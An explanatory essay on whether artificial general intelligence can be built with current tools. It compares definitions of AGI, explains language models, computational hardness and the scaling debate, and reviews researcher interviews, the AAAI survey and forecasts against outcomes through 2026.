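# Can artificial general intelligence be built with the tools computer science already has, and which obstacles are hard?

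## General intelligence, the current tools and what "hard" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual tasks that people can. A narrow AI system, such as a program that only plays chess, cannot. Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build AGI, and a few executives think it already exists. Many AI researchers think that the present methods of computer science, however far they are developed, will not produce AGI without a new discovery. It is difficult to tell who is right, partly because people on both sides use "AGI", "present methods" and "hard" to mean several things.

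### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and could be used almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts this history. People have since used the term for at least three different measurements.

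One definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To decide whether a system meets that definition, somebody has to look at which jobs it can take over; no laboratory test can settle it. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) discusses leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI used profit instead of jobs as the measure, making $100 billion in profits the condition for declaring AGI.

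Another definition is psychological. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, using tests adapted from those psychologists give people. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system must score all 100 to count as AGI.

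The third is about learning. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, objects that developers can get a high score on almost any task with enough training data, and that the score then reveals little about intelligence. Chollet cares instead about how little experience a system needs to learn a new skill. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

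Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, 57 points, a little over halfway to AGI by the psychological definition. GPT-4, from 2023, had 27. GPT-5 scored the full ten points in both mathematics and reading and writing, nine in general knowledge, seven in reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and zero in storing long-term memories, which includes retelling the gist of a story some time after hearing it. Yet in 2026 four scholars at UC San Diego, from philosophy, linguistics and data science, concluded that the language models of the day already were AGI. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of their argument, describes increasing levels of evidence. The lowest is literacy and adequate conversation, and the next is olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. Leading models had reached that second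 level. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the four scholars point out hardly any human achieves either.

The two groups mostly agreed about what the models could do, but they differ over what general intelligence has to include. Lasting memory is the clearest case. A defender of the San Diego view could point to people with severe amnesia, who form no new long-term memories but whom nobody would call unintelligent. Against that, the definition in Goertzel's book already included learning to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built, and a system that retains nothing can hardly be said to learn. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, takes this second view, and in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* he accuses the San Diego group of redefining what AGI has historically meant.

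Musser finds in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that, by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago. Musser adds that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in the same article that "we got AGI when we started to have language". People who require only breadth will date AGI much earlier than those who also require competence.

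Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a common version of the arrival claim through the competing definitions. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance certified it. The psychological and learning definitions did not, and the economic one gave no verdict without evidence of machines replacing workers. (One person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the comparison, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem better than it measures it.)

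Even if everyone accepted one definition of AGI, they would still have to choose which humans to compare machines with and how to test them. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd asks which humans a machine has to match, since employers hire specialists and not people picked at random. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme compares machines with skilled adults, whereas Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. There is also no agreed test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points this out in reply to the September announcements that AGI had arrived, none of which specified a definition.

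### The tools in use

Nearly all the systems in these arguments are large language models with other software around them. A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a "weight". An algorithm sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them slightly whenever the network makes a mistake, many billions of times over. Almost everyone uses a network design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. Its distinctive part is attention, a mechanism that identifies, for each word the network is processing, which other words in the text are most relevant to it.

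Training begins with prediction. The network reads a huge quantity of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the tokens so far are $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$ and the next one is in fact $x_t$, the penalty is

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave the right word a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. To produce text, the finished network picks a token from its own predictions, appends it, and predicts again. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry. The early gains came mostly from scaling, which means using more text, more computation and larger networks.

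A network with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. In the version used for ChatGPT, the reward reflects which of several answers people preferred. A later version needs neither human preferences nor worked solutions where a program can check the result. The model makes a batch of attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests. A program marks the attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more probable and the failures less so.

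According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to write out intermediate steps, go back on a bad one and check its own work. These written steps, called a chain of thought, help because a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token. A model that must give 17 × 24 at once has little computation to work with, but one that first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 can read both results back and add them. More steps allow more computation but take more time and money. Search uses computation in another way, by generating many candidate answers, testing or ranking them, and building on the best.

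A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Through the harness, a model can run code, consult a database, browse the web or call on other models. Notes matter because the model's weights usually stay fixed after training. A model that works on a project for a week does not remember the earlier days as a person would, so it rereads its notes. The choice of harness can greatly affect performance. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, in two harnesses and got best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of puzzles. Burnell and colleagues compare the difficulty of assessing a model with tools to that of deciding whether a person with a calculator has become more intelligent. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use.

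### Three toolboxes

"Today's tools are not enough for AGI" can be a modest claim or an enormous one, depending on what goes into the toolbox.

The narrow toolbox contains only today's large language models, made bigger and trained on more data. Evidence that it is insufficient is evidence against relying on scale alone, which few developers still do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from further training after the prediction stage and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

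The middle toolbox holds everything now in use: neural networks, reinforcement learning, search, long written reasoning, software tools, stored notes, and whatever engineers can build from them. It excludes any new basic idea. Calling it insufficient means that AGI requires something that more money and more careful work will not supply. If the toolbox is sufficient, it could produce what AI safety researchers call "prosaic AGI", which is AGI built from current techniques without learning anything new about how intelligence works. This has some precedent, since the developers of today's models did not start from a theory of intelligence either. Leon Bergen, one of the San Diego four, says in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful".

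The last toolbox, the wide one, includes every program that can run on a digital computer, even those nobody has thought of. Calling it insufficient means that nobody could ever write an AGI for such a machine. Establishing that requires an argument about computation itself, or about something in human thought that computation cannot reproduce, because the failures of present-day models cannot show what all possible programs are unable to do.

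Each toolbox contains the one before it, so if the wide toolbox is insufficient, the other two are as well. But a narrower toolbox can be insufficient even if the wide one is enough. A researcher can therefore consistently say that bigger language models will never be generally intelligent and that some computer program will be. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, criticizes today's machines but expects a better one. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet, and described one that is more compact than a person, has read less, and learns better.

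Quite a few public disagreements about AGI shrink once it is clear which tools each person means. A critic might say that language models are a dead end, and an engineer might reply that AGI is coming with the methods we have. If the critic means prediction at larger scale, and the engineer means prediction plus reinforcement learning and a good harness, both could be right. They really disagree only if the critic also thinks the engineer's additions will fail, and then they should argue about those additions.

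It is still unclear where the middle toolbox ends, because people disagree about what counts as a new basic idea. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and models were writing out intermediate steps before o1 appeared, so rewarding a model for chains of thought that end in a right answer could count as a new idea or as an old one that somebody finally got to work. Some people say that the raw intelligence already exists and only the right software around it is missing. Todd replies that if nobody has built that software yet, nobody has AGI yet. That is fair, but the middle toolbox includes things engineers have still to build, so it could be sufficient for AGI even though nobody has built AGI yet.

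### Three senses of "hard"

Computer scientists define "hard" precisely, by how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a library has $100 to spend on books. An atlas costs $60 and the librarian rates its usefulness at 9, a dictionary costs $50 and rates 7, and a history book costs $50 and rates 6. The best choice is the dictionary and the history book, for a total of 13. Buying the most useful book first gets the atlas, for a total of 9, and leaves only $40, which is too little for either of the others. Three books allow only eight possible selections, but $n$ books allow $2^n$, so for a hundred books a computer that checked a billion selections a second would need about 40 trillion years.

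The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, "Is there a selection of items that costs at most $100 and has a total rating of at least 13?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed selection by adding up its prices and its ratings. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question, but most computer scientists expect that they differ. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP. Choosing the best items within a budget is NP-hard.

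That sounds forbidding, but NP-hardness is a statement about exact answers to every possible case, including the nastiest ones. In practice a short program does the library's shopping easily. It fills in a table that gives, for each whole-dollar amount up to the budget and for the first $k$ books on the list, the best total that the amount can buy. The entry for $b$ dollars is

$$V(k,b)=\max\{V(k-1,b),\; V(k-1,\,b-c_k)+v_k\},$$

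where $c_k$ is the price of book $k$ and $v_k$ its rating; the two terms stand for leaving the book and buying it (if it costs more than $b$, only the first applies). A hundred books and $100 need about 10,000 entries. This doesn't contradict the hardness result. The table grows with the budget itself, and a budget thirty digits long is quick to write down but would need a table with around $10^{30}$ columns. Libraries do not have such budgets. It also matters that people cannot reliably solve the worst cases either, and AGI only has to match people.

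"AI-complete" is a looser term modelled on "NP-complete", which describes problems that are both NP-hard and in NP. A problem is AI-complete if solving it would take general intelligence, so that a machine able to solve it could do everything else too. The usual candidate is understanding ordinary language. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", arguing that predicting words well takes considerable knowledge of the world and that a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Musser counters that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

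Nobody has proved any such claim, and it is unclear what a proof would look like, since "general intelligence" has no agreed mathematical definition. In practice the label is a risky prediction, which is wrong if a machine can do the task but is good for nothing else. The standard cautionary example is chess, where a machine that did little else beat the world champion in 1997.

Researchers also often call a problem "hard" when nobody knows how to approach it. They have no experiment they are confident is worth running next, and no measure they could improve year by year. Whether a problem is hard in this sense depends more on what people know at the time than on the problem itself, and one good idea can suddenly change it.

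A problem can be hard in one of these ways and easy in another. It is clear how to break a modern cipher by trying every key, but doing so would take too much computation. A computer may need only seconds to check a formal proof of a theorem, even if mathematicians spent decades not knowing where to begin. Chess provably needs exponential time as the board grows, yet a phone beats any grandmaster on the ordinary board. And machines that were good at algebra were long unable to do some things a toddler does without effort, such as picking up an unfamiliar toy.

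Arguments go wrong when they switch from one sense of "hard" to another. A proof that a task is NP-hard does not show that the task needs general intelligence, or that a machine will do worse at it than a person. The claim that nobody knows how to make a model learn on the job describes the state of research, which could change within months, and does not prove that it is impossible.

### Judging a claim that something is out of reach

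When someone has said that a task is beyond the current tools and the field has since advanced, understanding the episode requires asking who made the claim, on what grounds, and what happened afterwards. A specialist who had worked on the problem for years had more to go on than a commentator, but may also have been more attached to the old methods. A mathematical argument, a run of failed attempts and a strong intuition deserve different amounts of trust, and they fail in different ways. The important details of what happened are which system did the task, under what conditions, with what help, and whether it did the task itself or only a test meant to represent it.

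The fourth question is whether success took a new tool or more of the old ones. The answer depends on when the claim was made, because "current tools" means the tools available when someone uses the phrase. A sceptic who wrote in 2019 that the methods of the time could not reason through unfamiliar problems was writing before models had learned through reinforcement to produce long chains of thought. If a 2026 model solves such problems with that technique, the sceptic may still have been right about the methods of 2019, but the same success would refute a sceptic who made the claim in 2025, when the technique was already in use.

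## What researchers answered when asked whether current tools are enough

In July 2017 the programmer Jeff Kaufman was trying to work out how seriously to take the risk from superintelligent machines. He interviewed Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University who works on machine learning, to learn why Littman saw little value in research on long-term AI risk. Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) records Littman's unusually direct answer to whether existing tools were enough to build artificial general intelligence.

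Littman thought people would probably build AGI eventually, but that it was very far off, both in years and in the technical and conceptual work remaining. Kaufman asked him whether prosaic AGI was possible, meaning AGI built mainly with deep neural networks and reinforcement learning. Littman thought these techniques, as they stood in 2017, were not enough because researchers still had deep conceptual problems to sort out. He still thought some program would probably achieve AGI.

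One of Littman's reasons was that deep learning had turned out to be more brittle than he expected when he started working in it. When he tried to replicate other people's results, the systems often performed well only if several parameters were within narrow ranges, and much worse otherwise. He gave a more general reason in a follow-up email. Physicists can extrapolate from what they know to distant galaxies or to higher concentrations of energy, but he thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as that kind of quantity. He called the idea that more raw computation would yield much more intelligence a "deeply unsubstantiated leap".

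He concluded that nobody could usefully work on the risks of superintelligence yet. If AGI is many breakthroughs away, nobody knows what it will look like, so nobody knows what to make safe. He also complained that researchers on AI risk drew conclusions that were consistent with each other but untested against the world. Because nobody could tell whether such work was progress, he assumed it wasn't. He was happier with research on how to specify what people want from a machine, which he does himself, but he valued it because it would be useful now.

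Kaufman had also interviewed Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, for the same project. He suspected that the underlying disagreement between Littman and people like Amodei was over whether existing tools were enough to build AGI. So he asked Littman to suppose that AGI needed only a lot more engineering. This was so far from what Littman believed that he had trouble reasoning about it. He guessed that even then he would not put loss of control among the most urgent problems, but he wasn't sure.

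One of Littman's two reasons, brittleness, was a fact about the systems of 2017, which he had tried to make work, but engineers can fix that sort of fault without a new theory. His other reason, the argument in the email, has held up less well, because more computation did make language models much more capable. His main claim, that the field needed new concepts, is harder to judge. The transformer appeared in June 2017, a few weeks before the conversation, and the training that produces long chains of thought came years later. Littman was right if those count as new concepts. But they are also deep networks and reinforcement learning, and if they are only that, the tools he doubted have gone much further than he expected.

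### Ninety-seven interviews in 2022

Five years later, Vael Gates asked a much larger group about the future of AI. *Interviews* describes Gates's conversations with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked in universities, and 38 were PhD students. The sample therefore represents working researchers, many of them young, better than it represents the field's famous names.

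Gates described an AI with the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, including a chief executive's or a scientist's, and asked whether it would ever exist and when. Of the 97 interviewees, 73 (75%) answered at some point that it would. Among those 73, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years, and 18% later than that, while 28% were very uncertain and gave a wide range. (The shares add up to more than 100% because several people gave more than one answer.) Only about a quarter of all the interviewees put AGI within 50 years. In a breakdown by field, nobody in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and is closest to language models, was in the group that expected it that soon, even though ChatGPT came out a few months later. The groups in this breakdown were small.

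Another 22% thought that AGI would never happen, most often because they could not see it coming from current progress. That is a weak argument for "never", because seeing no route to AGI from today's systems is a reason to doubt the middle toolbox but not the wide one.

We cannot tell from these answers whether respondents thought current methods were enough, although the answers are often cited that way. In a typical version of the question, Gates said that AI might keep scaling until it was general, "or maybe we hit a limit and we have to do a paradigm shift", and then asked for a date "regardless of how we get there". Someone who expected bigger networks to produce AGI in 40 years would have given the same answer as someone who expected it to come in 40 years from an idea no one has had yet.

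The percentages are also less precise than they look. One person read the transcripts and did most of the categorizing, with some help and corrections from Gates. That person knew who had said what, nobody else checked all of the categories, and Gates did not ask every interviewee every question. These problems would not turn 75% into 25%, but they do make a difference of a few points between two groups meaningless.

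The conversations sometimes address the tools more directly. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud*, from 2 February 2022, Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher in Toronto, recalls that he first admired a unified mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty. He then took up deep learning "reluctantly", because it was "such an effective set of tools, even though they were intellectually unsatisfying". He came to distrust the wish for a principled method because he thought people could easily use it to fool themselves into working on something for reasons other than its being a good idea.

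Duvenaud said that if he were trying his hardest to build AGI, he would gather hundreds of researchers, or join a large organisation, and run "massive experiments all day, every day". His plan did not involve looking for a missing concept, though he did not say outright that the tools of 2022 were enough. He guessed that in five or ten years expensive AI systems would do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well compared with humans, and that everything would change quickly some five or ten years after that. He called this his single most likely outcome but added that the truth was probably 10 or 20 years later.

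Littman and Duvenaud agreed that deep learning lacked a satisfying theory. Littman saw this as a reason to think that it would fall short of general intelligence. Duvenaud had decided that he could infer little from his dissatisfaction about how well the tools would work, and events in the four years since support him on that point.

### What 76% of AAAI's respondents doubted

The figure now quoted most often comes from AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's long-established professional society. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then the association's president, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers who worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. They also surveyed the wider membership, and 475 people responded. About a fifth of the respondents were students. Some 67% worked mainly for universities, and 19% worked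 mainly for companies' research departments.

*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (Brookings, 2025) reports that 76% of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that general intelligence would come from "scaling up current AI approaches". That may not mean 76% of all 475 people surveyed, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76% is a share of the people interested enough in AGI to answer them.

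A bigger difficulty is that "scaling up current AI approaches" could refer to more than one set of tools. "Scaling up" suggests only larger versions of the same systems, but "current AI approaches" could cover everything the members work on, including reinforcement learning, search and logic. Journalists and commentators interpreted the phrase differently. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the question as one about scaling up large language models. TechSpot described it as adding more computing power and data to current models. Brookings interpreted the answers as doubt about an approach that relies on predicting the next word, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that the vast majority of members did not think neural networks alone would be enough. That claim is much broader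 than Live Science's, since neural networks can do many things besides predict words, such as learn by trial and reward or control a robot.

If respondents took the question to be about making language models bigger, then at most 76% of them doubt the middle toolbox, and the true share could be far lower. The middle toolbox contains the narrow one, so the 76% includes everyone who doubts the middle toolbox, along with anyone who doubts only the narrow one.

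Some researchers could truthfully tick "very unlikely" on AAAI's form while believing that existing methods will lead to AGI. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026), for example, argues that returns from enlarging a single model are diminishing and have become a bottleneck. It proposes agentic AI as the remedy, meaning systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks in many steps, often with several models working together. Engineers already use these methods.

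AAAI also asked what percentage of symbolic AI techniques, at a minimum, human-level reasoning would require. Symbolic AI is the older tradition in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules, as a chess program or a logic solver does, instead of learning everything from examples. Of those who answered, 61.8% said 50% or more (including 24.8% who said 75% or more), and the other 38.2% said 25% or less. Respondents may have pictured quite different things, because it is not obvious what half-symbolic reasoning would look like.

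Still, symbolic AI is an old tool. The AAAI panel traces it to the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program from the 1950s, and notes that solvers in this tradition already verify computer hardware. IBM's *Beyond big models* reports that Rossi herself thinks AGI, if anyone ever achieves it, will come from combining neural networks with structured reasoning and not from deep learning alone. If that only means joining two existing technologies, the middle toolbox is enough. A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result already leaves part of its reasoning to exact symbolic computation. The middle toolbox is not enough if joining them properly needs a new idea. The AAAI panel left this open, listing among the challenges in its chapter on reasoning the question of whether AGI-level reasoning requires breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods.

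The panel was more optimistic in the chapter on robots and other embodied AI. It judged that researchers "may have some (or most?) of the building blocks" for an agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, and it saw no intrinsic obstacles so far.

It matters too when people answered. OpenAI released o1, with its long chains of thought, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. The panel was at work during exactly those months, so the meaning of "current approaches" was changing while AAAI was asking about them. And since two-thirds of the respondents were academics, most had no access to the models that companies had not yet released. (Company researchers knew more, but they also had reasons to be hopeful about what their employers were selling.)

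In July 2025, Brookings also used the survey to support the conclusion that AGI was remote. This does not follow, because whatever AGI needs beyond scaling may not be far off. Respondents who expected to need more symbolic AI, for example, might have expected to have it soon.

### The dispute over scaling

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, ask whether scaling existing deep learning will be enough or whether AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. They call this "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". (Language models drafted most of their text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

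The dispute covers two closely related questions, which by their account people often treat separately. Will more computation keep bringing improvements? And if it does, will those improvements add up to general intelligence? A person can say yes to the first and no to the second. The penalty for bad predictions, described earlier, falls roughly like

$$L(C)=a\,C^{-b}$$

as the computation $C$ spent on training grows, where $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. If $b$ were 0.05, every tenfold increase in computation would cut the penalty by about 11%. An optimist sees in such a curve a regularity that has held over several orders of magnitude, with no reason to expect it to break at any particular point. A pessimist sees that each further 11% costs ten times as much as the last. They agree about the curve. And neither can read off it which abilities a model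 will have at a given penalty, which is what the second question is about.

According to Sarma and colleagues, people who think scaling will suffice also count on software tools, access to stored documents, chains of thought and "incremental architectural improvements". Other researchers expect to need "targeted innovations", such as a better way to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and stronger critics think today's systems lack something fundamental. The first two groups may be hoping for much the same research, but they differ over how large an improvement has to be before it counts as a new idea.

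Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award for work on deep learning, disagrees with the optimists more strongly. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told AFP that nobody would get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", according to Fortune (2025), which added that most of AAAI's respondents seemed to agree with him. That remark rejects only the narrow toolbox, but Sarma and colleagues also attribute to LeCun the view that language models that generate text token by token are fundamentally incapable of human-level intelligence. In this view, they lack planning, sensory contact with the world, and a world model, which is an internal model that predicts what will happen next. Adding reinforcement learning and a better harness would not satisfy him if the language model stayed at the centre. His own proposal, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, is still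 a neural network, but it learns by observing the world and predicts abstract descriptions of what it will see instead of the next word. Whether that would be a new basic idea or another kind of deep learning is debatable, so if it succeeded, LeCun's opponents could argue that existing tools had been enough.

Sarma and colleagues class LeCun and the more sceptical Gary Marcus as "paradigm shift advocates". Their "scaling maximalists", such as Amodei, expect scaling to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A third camp, the "economic skeptics", mainly doubts that capable AI would change the economy quickly. Members of this camp can believe that current tools are enough and still give a late date, so a late date is weak evidence that someone doubts the tools.

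Some of the evidence favours neither side. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that language models will use up the public stock of high-quality text written by people between 2026 and 2032. That threatens the narrow toolbox most. The middle toolbox depends less on how much people have written, because reinforcement learning lets a model produce its own practice material where a program can check the answer. It is less clear whether this works as well for tasks with no checkable answer.

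Sudden jumps in ability, which once seemed to be strong evidence that scale produces something new, may be partly an effect of how researchers score tests. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of completely correct answers goes from about 11% to about 60%. A researcher who marks only whole answers sees a leap, even though the model's accuracy on each digit improved steadily. Sarma and colleagues point out that this undermines claims of sudden breakthroughs but fits the idea that scale brings regular gains. It also means that a model which fails a test almost completely may be closer to passing than it appears from its score.

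To settle the dispute, they suggest watching what happens when companies spend $10 billion or more on training a single model. The optimists gain support if the results carry over to truly unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long, many-step problems, and the sceptics gain support if performance there stays brittle. But nobody runs this experiment cleanly, because companies change their training methods and harnesses while they increase the computation. A success would therefore show that some mixture of today's tools worked, but it wouldn't show how much scale contributed. A failure would be more informative, because it would count against the whole mixture.

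### Dates instead of tools

Most surveys ask researchers when AGI will arrive, and people then infer from the dates what the respondents think of current tools. The largest series, described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which was run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Sarma and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. But when the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116, even though machines that outperform humans at every task could presumably do every job. Slow adoption may explain part of this 69-year gap, but answers that change this much with the question are a poor guide to what researchers think about neural networks.

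The Forecasting Research Institute has since started asking more often. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) sends monthly surveys to computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as to members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covered 339 experts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

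LEAP defined AGI strictly. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every occupation that is not mainly physical, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. LEAP asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert answered 80% and, assuming that it happened, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

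The headline date applies only if the event happens at all, so it is easy to misread. Multiplying the two medians gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 ($0.8 \times 0.5$) and about 20% by 2039. This estimate is rough, since the two medians may come from different people, but it puts a 50% chance somewhat after 2050.

LEAP's numbers are compatible with a wide range of opinions about whether current tools are enough. A researcher who believes existing methods are sufficient could give these answers because they think companies might need decades of engineering to cover every occupation, the price might stay too high, or a majority of the panel might be slow to agree. Someone who is sure that a new idea is necessary could still say 2035 if they expect somebody to have it by 2030.

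In the same survey, the panel forecast the length of software task that AI models would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this length by the time a human expert would need for the task. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the year's expected progress had come within three weeks.

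Opinions about AI's importance had moved less. LEAP asked in summer 2025, and again in this round, how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate a 7 and electricity an 8. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

Later in 2026, forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved their expected date for an AI that outclasses the best human AI researchers to 2027, chiefly because AI now speeds up AI research. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Those researchers presumably think the technology is powerful, but they need not think it leads to AGI without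 a new idea, because they could also want to slow down out of concern about a flawed system with access to enough computers.

### How the forecasts turned out

By October 2026, some of the predictions could be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd reckons that if they said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

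| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
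| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more bullish than most people's, so the typical miss was larger than the table shows. The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 the Expert Survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. LEAP's experts were more hopeful in 2025, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the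 end of 2027.

Todd blames his forecasting misses on two errors of his own, neither of which concerned the tools. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he assumed a rate between the old one and the new one, but the faster rate continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If each step forward multiplies a low score by about the same factor, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. But people who see a gain of two points tend to expect another two, so they predict that 10% will become 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both errors, and his forecasts improved.

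These results are some evidence in favour of current tools. In March 2025 Todd named four drivers of progress that he expected to keep working until 2028: training on text, reinforcement learning, extra computation while a model is answering, and the software that turns models into agents. All four belong to the middle toolbox, and all were still working in October 2026. Sceptics who expected these methods to stall soon after early 2025 were wrong. The record is also a reason to distrust any expert, however distinguished, who says that a specific, measurable task is decades away and whose only evidence is that it feels hard.

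But a forecaster can badly underestimate the speed of progress and still be right that current tools will fall short of AGI. Forecasters prefer questions with numerical answers, so a comparison like Todd's will leave out any ability that nobody has a good test for, even an essential one. GPT-5, described earlier, scored full marks in mathematics and zero in storing long-term memories, so fast progress on one ability is weak evidence of progress on another. The misses also share a cause. The faster trend that began in 2024 accounts for much of the surprise in mathematics, programming and revenue, so the evidence is closer to one large miss than to half a dozen separate ones.

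Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. If AGI is defined by the work it can take over, this deserves more weight than the mathematics. The test scores alone would have suggested a larger effect, but its absence doesn't prove that the tools are lacking, because employers can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

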